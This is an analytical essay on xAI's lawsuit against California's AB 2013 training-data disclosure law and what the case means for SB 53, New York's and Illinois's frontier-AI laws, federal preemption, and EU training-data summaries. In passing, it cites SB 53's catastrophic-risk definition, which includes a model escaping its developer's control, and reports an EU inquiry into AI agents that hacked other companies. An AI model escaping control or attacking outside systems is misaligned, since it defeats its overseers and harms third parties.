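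The Ninth Circuit panel in xAI's case is also bound by the November ruling on California's climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, unless a larger panel overrules it. The ruling is a published opinion, and one panel can't overrule another. It held that a company's factual report about its own operations can be commercial speech, even if it isn't an advertisement. WilmerHale thought a request for rehearing by a larger panel was likely and put the deadline at about 23 November.

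### Four outcomes and four kinds of duty

The panel could uphold AB 2013 under Zauderer, uphold it under Central Hudson, rule against xAI only because its evidence was thin, or reverse Judge Bernal and apply strict scrutiny. The table shows how each result would probably affect four kinds of disclosure. It covers only free-speech claims. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it manages dangerous capabilities in its models. A risk assessment is the company's conclusion about what a particular model might do.

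| Outcome for AB 2013 | Training-data summaries | Safety frameworks | Risk assessments | Reports to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld under Zauderer | Safe from most speech claims if they ask for facts | Safer where companies describe what they already do | Little help, because forecasts are not purely factual | Safer for factual reports, such as notice of an accident |
| Upheld under Central Hudson | Valid in principle, but each state needs evidence for its own law | Defensible with evidence if they concern a product that people can use | Little help for contested forecasts | Factual reports probably survive, as Oregon's did |
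| Upheld because xAI's evidence was thin | In force, but open to a better-prepared challenge | No change | No change | No change |
| Reversed under strict scrutiny | In serious danger throughout the circuit | In danger, though the state has a stronger interest than informing consumers | In the most danger | Less exposed, because AB 2013 requires no such reports |

Even if California wins, laws that require risk assessments would still be hard to defend because of the climate ruling. One of the two climate laws, SB 261, would have required companies to report how climate change might harm their finances. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy. The judges contrasted this with a factual report of past emissions. A win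 under Zauderer wouldn't help a state defend a law like SB 261, because Zauderer covers only factual disclosures.

The last row depends on why the panel reversed. If the judges accepted xAI's argument that speech is commercial only if it does no more than propose a transaction, almost every disclosure law in the circuit would face strict scrutiny, but they could hardly accept that argument after the climate ruling. If they objected to something peculiar to AB 2013, such as its requiring summaries for chatbots that nobody uses any more, another legislature could avoid the problem by covering only new models.

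Laws that require reports to regulators are less vulnerable to legal challenge, but they could still fail. *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, left open how strictly courts should review these laws, and the Ninth Circuit had already applied strict scrutiny to two of them in 2024.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the AI safety law that a Ninth Circuit decision would affect most directly. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

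The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

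SB 53 contains all the kinds of duty in the table except a training-data summary, so different parts of it could meet different fates.

The basic transparency report is the easiest part to defend. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. These facts describe a product on offer more plainly than AB 2013's summaries do. But a release date doesn't propose a transaction either, so xAI's narrowest definition of commercial speech would exclude it too. Judges may hesitate to adopt a definition with that result.

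SB 53 also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a social network's existing moderation policies might be commercial speech. A safety framework resembles those policies because the company describes its own rules in its own words. But SB 53 goes further by requiring a company without a policy to create one, on subjects the state has chosen.

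The summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend. A large developer must publish them when it releases a new model, along with the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A company might have to estimate whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, which looks more like SB 261's predictions than like a count of data points. The connection to a purchase is also weaker than for training data. The people most at risk from a biological weapon aren't the ones buying the model, and a law firm choosing a chatbot has little reason to compare products by that risk.

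California has two reasonable answers. First, SB 53 requires developers to summarise assessments they have carried out under their own frameworks, so much of the content is historical fact, such as which tests they ran, who ran them and what happened. The *Stolfi* majority similarly treated the factors behind a price increase as facts about the past. Second, even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is a far more compelling interest than helping people choose between Grok and ChatGPT.

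Strict scrutiny would still require California to show that it had no less restrictive way of achieving this. In the climate case, the judges suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. The legislature anticipated the first suggestion for AI by stating in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. California's lawyers could cite this finding, although they would still need evidence for it. The second suggestion would have an odd result, because a state that cannot require a company to describe its safety tests might require particular tests instead, which most developers would presumably like less.

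Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The legislature exempted these reports from California's public-records law. Incident reports are mostly factual, so the requirement to file them would probably survive even if the requirement to publish assessments did not. The quarterly summaries also contain predictions, but companies submit them to the state in confidence and do not have to address the public.

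### Why SB 53 is safer on trade secrets

AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets developers make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, in the documents they publish. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

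Sokhansanj calls provisions like this a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim but also reduces transparency somewhat. This one should defeat most such claims, because a company that may remove a secret can hardly say the state forced it to publish that secret. Transparency suffers because the developer makes the first decision about what counts as secret. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for a document that doesn't comply, and the five-year rule means the evidence should still exist.

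The redactions help less against a free speech challenge, because a company could redact its secrets and still object to writing the rest. The exemption would matter somewhat under Central Hudson, since it reduces what the state requires companies to disclose.

California's legislators could copy this exemption into AB 2013 whatever the Ninth Circuit does. A developer could then write "licensed legal documents" and state that it had withheld the supplier's name. This would make xAI's property claim much weaker, and the state would lose little, since the summaries that companies published in early 2026 named no datasets.

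SB 53 also has a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent back to the trial judge the question of whether SB 253 can stand without the duty to report the emissions of suppliers and customers. WilmerHale considers this the most consequential question still open in the case, because the valid duties could be struck down along with the invalid one. Under SB 53, a court that struck down the requirement to publish risk assessments would have a clear instruction to leave the requirements on release dates and incident reports in force.

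xAI has so far treated the two Californian laws differently, suing over AB 2013 while stating that it complies with SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the amending bill, introduced on 6 January, would largely align the act with SB 53. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

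Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. All three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028.

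This similarity increases the influence of any decision about SB 53. If the Ninth Circuit struck down its requirement to publish risk assessments, a developer challenging New York's law could cite the opinion and point to the nearly identical wording, though a judge there could still disagree. A ruling for California would likewise give the other states most of their defence.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to pay an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028, to check whether they have complied with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on company premises and take no copies.

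SB 315's audit requirement deals with trade secrets well but creates a new speech problem. SB 53 has a developer publish its own account, while SB 315 may make it publish an outsider's conclusion that it has broken the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message, as an unfavourable audit would. Illinois can reply that public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions on their financial statements, and that this auditor checks compliance with a statute rather than judging AI policy.

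As a fallback, Illinois could also publish the redacted audit itself, since developers must send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Supreme Court suggested this approach in *Riley*. But a company could cite the same alternative as proof that the state does not need to make the developer publish anything.

### Could the case end all AI transparency laws?

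Transformer makes the broadest claim about the lawsuit, in a headline that says it could "kill all AI transparency laws". The article itself says that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but that a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten other AI laws less. That seems right, because a trade secrets ruling would depend on whether a law protects secrets, which SB 53 does, and a vagueness ruling would depend on AB 2013's own wording.

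For Transformer's headline to come true, xAI would have to win on free speech grounds, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have to cover safety frameworks and incident reports as well as training data. Courts in New York and Illinois would then have to agree, or the Supreme Court would have to impose the same rule nationwide. Transformer's sources, who support California, think xAI will probably fail at the first step.

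The climate ruling makes the third step unlikely as well. A three-judge panel can distinguish training-data summaries from emissions reports, but it can't hold that factual reports are never commercial speech. The main threat to every disclosure law is the Supreme Court, where PhRMA's petition against *Stolfi* was the more immediate opportunity for a new rule. Judge Koh's 2025 opinion in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* already lists 20 states and the District of Columbia as supporters of Oregon, including California, Illinois, New York and Washington.

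Whitmer and Rashkovich describe the danger more accurately when they call a victory for xAI a "roadmap" for challenging other laws. A company would still have to sue, and each state could defend its law with that law's own text and its own evidence. But lawsuits are expensive, and the threat of one can deter legislators before anyone files it. A legislator in a small state may drop a disclosure bill because her attorney general cannot afford expert witnesses on how consumers use the disclosures. A narrow win for California under Central Hudson could have the same effect, so the state's supporters have good reason to want the court to apply Zauderer even though they expect California to win.

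### Training-data bills in other states

New York has come closest to copying AB 2013. Its Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, A 6578, passed the Assembly on 10 June 2025 and the Senate on 4 June 2026. FastDemocracy's *A 6578* lists the bill's return to the Assembly that day as the last action and shows no signature or veto from Hochul. A long wait is normal in New York, where legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Hochul signed it that December.

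MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* lists the bill alongside restrictions on chatbots for minors and on the use of personal data to set prices. According to BillTrack50, the bill would require developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, on their websites. The key phrase, "high-level summary," also appears in AB 2013.

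If Hochul signs New York's bill, xAI could bring a similar lawsuit there, and the Second Circuit might disagree with the Ninth. The Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when appeals courts have reached opposite answers, so the bill could speed up a national decision on whether such laws are valid.

Washington's legislators introduced a comparable bill, HB 1168, in January 2025 but did not pass it that year. Washington is in the Ninth Circuit, so a published opinion in xAI's case would apply directly to any law the state passed. Its legislators therefore have more reason than New York's to wait for the decision.

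California has considered a more demanding bill, AB 412, which would make developers keep track of the copyrighted works they use and answer copyright owners who ask about them. That would help the illustrator who learns almost nothing from an AB 2013 summary, but it would cost developers far more. In July 2025 it became a two-year bill, which meant it could not advance until 2026. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) welcomed the delay. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the bill as a threat to small developers. If the Ninth Circuit held that AB 2013's summaries are too burdensome, a record of individual works would be very hard to defend as a public disclosure.

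### Training-data bills in Congress

Two federal bills take different approaches. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in 2026, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure rules for the most important general-purpose models. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that developers would have to explain where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect user data.

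Leaving the details to an agency would fix a weakness of AB 2013. The FTC could say how long a summary must be, publish an example and answer questions, which would make a vagueness claim much harder to win. It could also collect evidence about what consumers understand before writing the rules. But the First Amendment also binds Congress, so a company could still bring xAI's speech claim against the FTC. The company might well have to sue in Washington, DC, where the federal appeals court held in its 2014 case on meat labels that Zauderer isn't limited to preventing deception.

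The TRAIN Act, a Senate bill that Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let a copyright owner subpoena records that identify the works a developer used in training. The owner would need a good-faith belief that the developer had trained on her work. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise. The bill would not require a public summary.

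The illustrator would get a much better answer from this than from AB 2013. The procedure would also be easier to defend against a claim of compelled speech, because courts routinely order companies to hand over documents. The TRAIN Act does little for anyone else, however. A hospital, for example, would have no right to ask whether a model learned from patients' records. Neither federal bill was known to have become law by early December 2026.

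### How to draft a law that would survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments, and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They also recommend connecting the disclosure to an AI product and its development or use, especially where this helps users evaluate the model. They think, for example, that a law requiring companies to disclose training-data sources would be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to assess possible bias.

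New York's A 6578 fits these principles well. A developer's sources are factual information about a product that people use, and the developer can name them without taking a view on whether training on copyrighted work is fair. The principles would help the state argue that the required summaries are commercial speech, and perhaps that Zauderer applies.

But AB 2013 does almost as well, and Judge Bernal was still unsure what the state wanted to achieve and whether the law demanded too much. Sokhansanj and Arnold say that government lawyers may have to deal with such questions, but the three principles do little to help legislators prepare for them.

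New York's legislators could borrow from SB 53 and from Oregon. They could state the law's purpose in its text, hold hearings at which business customers explain how they would use a summary, and limit the law to models that people can still use. A trade-secret exemption would answer most of the property claim, and letting the attorney general publish a sample summary would answer much of the vagueness claim. None of these changes would add much to developers' costs, and some would reduce them.

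The advice is more useful for bills that require companies to judge harm. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes two California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children every year. An independent auditor would report on child safety to the attorney general. Each bill had passed its first chamber by the end of May. The yearly assessments resemble the reports calling for opinions about harmful content that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *NetChoice*. A legislator who followed Sokhansanj and Arnold would ask chatbot companies for facts, such as how many users under 18 they have, how they check ages and how often a conversation about self-harm triggered a warning.

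Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that badly drafted laws can create precedents that make better ones harder to defend. For example, California wanted investors to know about financial risks from climate change, and because of the climate ruling, every state that wants AI risk assessments published now has to explain why its law is different.

### The federal push against state AI laws

State disclosure laws also face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to publish a review of burdensome state laws within 90 days.

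Disclosure laws were one of the order's express targets. The review had to identify state laws that may "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The commission's power to do this is doubtful, since Congress created it to regulate communications, not AI models.

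The order refers only to unconstitutional disclosure laws, and the courts decide which laws those are. In March Judge Bernal declined to find that AB 2013 probably violates the Constitution, which makes it harder to argue that the order applies to it. A victory for xAI would give the task force a precedent to use against other states.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when the two conflict, or when an agency acts within powers Congress has given it. The order therefore depends mostly on lawsuits and withholding some federal money from states. The federal government joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April 2026. Reports on the AB 2013 appeal mention no federal brief, although that case raises the disclosure question much more directly.

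Congress, unlike the president, could block state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

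SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would be obvious candidates for suspension under that wording. AB 2013 is a less clear case. A company that wants to avoid publishing the summaries it requires could argue that they describe data used in a system's "development". But the duty arises only when a developer makes a system available to Californians, so the state could argue that it regulates products on its market and doesn't restrict how companies develop models.

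The Trump administration has also become more interested in AI safety. According to Latham & Watkins, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A voluntary review raises no compelled-speech problem, but it doesn't replace the state laws.

Two of those laws allow for a federal substitute. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as SB 53's, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. Illinois's provision is broader, and Latham & Watkins thinks it could extend to audits and risk assessments if the federal government adopted suitable requirements. Provisions like these could let developers avoid reporting the same thing twice without requiring states to give up their laws in exchange for a promise of federal rules.

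None of this had removed a state disclosure law by early December 2026. Congress had not enacted the June draft or any other general ban on state AI laws, and states had kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" as Governor Newsom worked through another set of AI bills before his 30 September deadline.

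Even if a federal law replaced the state laws, xAI's main argument would remain undecided. The House draft would require companies to disclose catastrophic risks, which is closer than anything in AB 2013 to the kind of forecasting requirement that failed in the climate case. A developer exempted from SB 53 by such a law could then challenge the federal duty as compelled speech.

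## What the case means for disclosure rules outside the United States

The First Amendment and the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment restrict only American governments, so no ruling in this case can strike down a disclosure law in the European Union or anywhere else outside the United States. Foreign judges would also find little in the ruling to apply, because Zauderer and Central Hudson are tests of American constitutional law.

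Commentators have mostly ignored the case's effects outside the United States. Jones Walker describes wider effects only on American rules, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology list no foreign law among the authorities in their brief. CAIDP is an exception, calling the implications "national and potentially global". It expects a win for California to encourage other jurisdictions to require transparency, and a broad constitutional defeat to discourage them. But CAIDP doesn't name any foreign law, so any connection between this lawsuit and a particular foreign rule is an inference.

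### What could carry over

Regulators in Brussels or London could use evidence from the case more easily than its legal reasoning. If the case returns to Judge Bernal, xAI will have to show how disclosure harms it, and California will have to show what people learn from the summaries. Good evidence on either question could be useful abroad, but there is none yet because the trial court proceedings are on hold.

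Part of xAI's trade-secret argument could also be used outside the United States. xAI claims that a competitor who learns a source's name can get the same data, and a company could make that business argument to any government. xAI's claim that California must pay for a secret it destroys, however, depends on the US Constitution.

Companies might also write a single summary for all markets, which would make the strictest law the standard for all of them. So far they haven't done this. Anthropic's European summary gives a crawling period that its Californian one lacked, and OpenAI covers all its systems on one short page for California but files separate European summaries for several models.

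For now, European disclosure rules probably influence the California case more than the case influences them. Anyone in California can read a summary that a company posts for Europe, so it matters less that the documents are separate. Even if xAI won its case, Californians could still look up what Grok trained on. A fact on a public web page is no longer a trade secret anywhere, so each European summary reduces what xAI can claim as property in California. Its speech claim is different, since a company doesn't lose its right to stay silent in California because a foreign government made it speak.

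### What the European Union requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, can do many kinds of task. The duty also covers models released under open-source licences.

The EU's phrase "sufficiently detailed" is no clearer than California's "high-level summary", but the EU's legislators told the European Commission's AI Office to provide a form. The Commission published the resulting *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses.

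The most demanding questions are about scraped websites. A company must name its crawlers, explain what they are for and how they behave (at paywalls, for example), and say when it collected the data and from what kinds of site. It must also list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this list.

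An illustrator could search such a list for the site that hosts her portfolio, which is much more than she gets from an AB 2013 summary. She still wouldn't learn whether the company used a particular drawing. If her site isn't listed, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that the company tell her on request whether it scraped the site.

For datasets that anyone can download, a company must give the name and a link if the dataset is "large", meaning more than 3 percent of all the public datasets it used for that type of data. The Commission asks for much less about other sources:

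- **Licensed data:** whether the company has commercial licences from rightsholders, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- **Other private datasets:** their names if these are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- **User data:** whether the company trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services those were.
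- **Synthetic data:** whether it trained on the output of AI models, and which models.

The European form also has a section for everything else, such as media that a company digitised itself. The books that Anthropic scanned would clearly belong there. Johnston complained that the company's Californian summary didn't mention them.

### How the template protects trade secrets

xAI told Judge Bernal that the sources, size and cleaning of its datasets were all secret. The Commission dealt with each of these when it designed the form.

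The European Commission protected information about the size of training datasets by asking companies only for one of three very broad ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The Commission also doesn't ask for the exact mixture of sources. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, finds that the ranges often group very different models together, while the questions about sources reveal real differences between companies. Open Future, an advocacy group that had drafted its own template, wanted precise figures and argues in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission weakened the requirements for detail.

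EU rules let companies keep even more about their data cleaning confidential. A company has to describe how it removes illegal content and honors rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. The European Commission expressly exempts the selection of data to make a model more capable, which is the part a competitor would most like to copy. AB 2013 is broader because it covers every kind of data cleaning.

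How much detail the Commission requires about a source depends on who already knows about it. The Commission asks little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licences. If xAI had licensed a private archive of legal briefs from its rightsholder, it would only have to tick boxes indicating that it used licensed data and that the data was text. But if it had scraped enough content from Justia, the legal site mentioned in its motion, it would have to list the domain.

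California's SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from the document it publishes. The Commission instead tried to avoid asking for trade secrets. That makes the summaries easier to compare, but a company that considers its list of domains a secret has no obvious way to withhold it.

The Commission also settled two points that xAI calls unconstitutionally vague in AB 2013. It defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data", and it limits the summary to data used in training, from the first stage through fine-tuning. California could adopt both without asking developers for anything new.

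### The two duties compared

The table follows the twelve topics in AB 2013 and then adds some other differences.

| Topic | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, top 10 percent of scraped domains, much less on private data |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Only the purpose of the crawlers |
| Size | Number of data points, in general ranges | One of three ranges for each type of data |
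| Types of data | Types of labels, or general characteristics | Types of content, and languages |
| Copyright | Whether any data is protected, or all of it is in the public domain | No single yes-or-no question; measures to respect opt-outs |
| Purchase or licence | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders |
| Personal information | Whether the datasets include any | No single yes-or-no question; separate questions on user data |
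| Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include any | Nothing |
| Cleaning | Whether and why | Only removal of illegal content and respect for opt-outs |
| Collection period | Period, and whether it continues | Period for scraped data; latest date for all data |
| First use in development | Dates | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Whether, what type, and which models made it |
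| User data | No separate topic | Whether the company trained on it, and from which services |
| Older systems | Every system released since 1 January 2022 | Models from before 2 August 2025 by 2 August 2027, with explained gaps |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under a separate law | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law covers more subjects, including some that the Commission left out, such as dates of first use, but the European rules require much more information about scraped websites and carry far larger fines. Shen and colleagues place most of what both laws require at their lowest level of transparency, descriptions of data. The European list of domains comes closer to showing people whether a company used their work, but it doesn't provide the membership access that the paper recommends.

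Since 2 August 2025, the European duty has required a summary for each new model by the day it goes on the market. Companies have two more years for models they released earlier, and they can explain any gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. Grok-1 to Grok-4 all came out before that date, so xAI has until August 2027 to document any of them that it offered in Europe. California gave it until 1 January 2026 and made no allowance for missing records. Under Central Hudson, xAI could cite the European approach as evidence that a government can get useful summaries while burdening companies less.

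### What xAI has published in Europe

xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. A little over six months later it published its first European summary, for Grok 4.5, dated 8 July 2026. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) followed on 29 July, and an update for Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

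xAI left the most sensitive questions largely unanswered. Where the form calls for a list of domains, it wrote that the most relevant ones include research repositories, patent databases, "legal/government resources" and community sites. It named none of them. It has a possible excuse, because the Commission's notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form". But the form itself gives "example.com" as the kind of entry it wants and suggests a downloadable file, so a paragraph of categories probably isn't enough.

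The company also named no large public dataset. That answer can be complete only if no single dataset made up more than 3 percent of the total for its type, which would require at least 34 datasets. xAI may have used that many, but readers can't tell from its summary.

The August version is more specific in some places. xAI disclosed that it used anonymised data from Cursor, a coding tool, to turn Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6, and that it consults the US Trade Representative's list of piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude. The new version is vaguer elsewhere, and its answer about domains no longer mentions patent databases or legal resources.

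Naming Cursor and X probably does xAI little harm, because competitors can't just collect the same data. This fits xAI's theory that a source's name is valuable when others could use it. It also suggests that xAI can be specific about some sources without harm, so it would need to explain to Judge Bernal which other sources are different.

xAI answered "No" when the form asked whether it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice with its commitments to respect copyright opt-outs. It had announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the code's chapter on safety and security. Staying out of the copyright chapter doesn't exempt it from the summary, which is a legal duty.

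xAI's summaries are no worse than its competitors'. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades them for transparency and usefulness, using a method by Blankvoort and colleagues. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Grok 4.5 a C for both, Claude Opus 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. The best grades went mostly to smaller or publicly backed projects, such as the French company Pleias. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no company had listed the websites it crawled.

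In the Grok summary, xAI doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, but it does mention filtering, keyword rules and classifiers. AIAL was therefore a little unfair to xAI when it wrote that the summary mentions neither that removal nor any other relevant measure against illegal content. Still, the measures xAI mentions are close to the examples printed on the form, so its answer reveals very little about what it does.

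### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

Some of the requests concerned training data. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she didn't name them. xAI had already published a summary by then, so it would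 be among them only if it had not answered informal questions.

A company that doesn't answer can get a second request and then a fine. None of these accounts reports a fine over a summary. The better-known European inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is about AI agents that hacked other companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, October 2026).

Enforcement seems to have led companies to publish more summaries. AIAL had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December, including several from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance. The number of models it thought lacked a summary also rose, from 20 to 46, so some of the increase may come from new releases and a wider search. The counts also don't measure the quality of the summaries, and the AI Office won't check whether a company used specific works.

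In California, Bonta has issued no guidance and brought no known case under AB 2013, while the European Commission wrote a form, waited a year and then began asking about missing summaries. If companies' Californian summaries improve in 2027, European pressure may be the reason.

European requirements could also become stricter. In September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on possible copyright measures, which covers the use of protected works in AI and takes responses until 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

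### Whether a company could challenge the European duty

Accounts of the Commission's enforcement include no lawsuit against the summary requirement, on either trade secret or free expression grounds. Such a challenge would most naturally come in an appeal against a fine.

A company would find it harder to challenge disclosure rules on trade-secret grounds in the EU than in California. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 expressly allows laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public for public-interest reasons. The company would have to rely on its fundamental rights to property and to conduct a business, which EU law lets legislators limit proportionately. The Commission prepared for this argument by explaining in its notice how it had weighed trade secrets against the interests of rightsholders and others. A court might disagree with that balance on one item,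 and the list of domains would be the best target because it is the most detailed.

Free expression is also a weaker objection in Europe. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to share it, and the European Commission cites the right to receive it as a reason to require the summaries. American courts also consider listeners' interests, which is partly why they protect commercial speech, but xAI's case starts from the speaker's right to stay silent. A European judge would be more likely to start by asking whether the disclosure duty was proportionate.

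### South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a narrower duty. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medicine or hiring, must plan how to explain the system's results, including an overview of its training data where technically feasible. The duty depends on how people use the system, so unlike AB 2013, it wouldn't require a public summary for every chatbot.

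The United Kingdom came close to adopting a much stronger rule in 2025. The House of Lords voted several times to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used, but the government had the House of Commons remove the amendments. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law that June, imposes no such duty. It gave ministers nine months to report on copyright and AI, including on what developers should disclose.

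Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338, in December 2024. It would require developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted content they used in training. The Chamber of Deputies was still considering it at the end of 2025.

The British and Brazilian proposals are mainly meant to help copyright owners, whereas California defends AB 2013 as a way to inform consumers. Evidence from California about whether users understand the summaries would therefore be of limited use in Britain or Brazil. Evidence about whether naming data sources helped a developer's competitors would be more useful, because companies can object that disclosure helps competitors wherever a government asks what they trained on.
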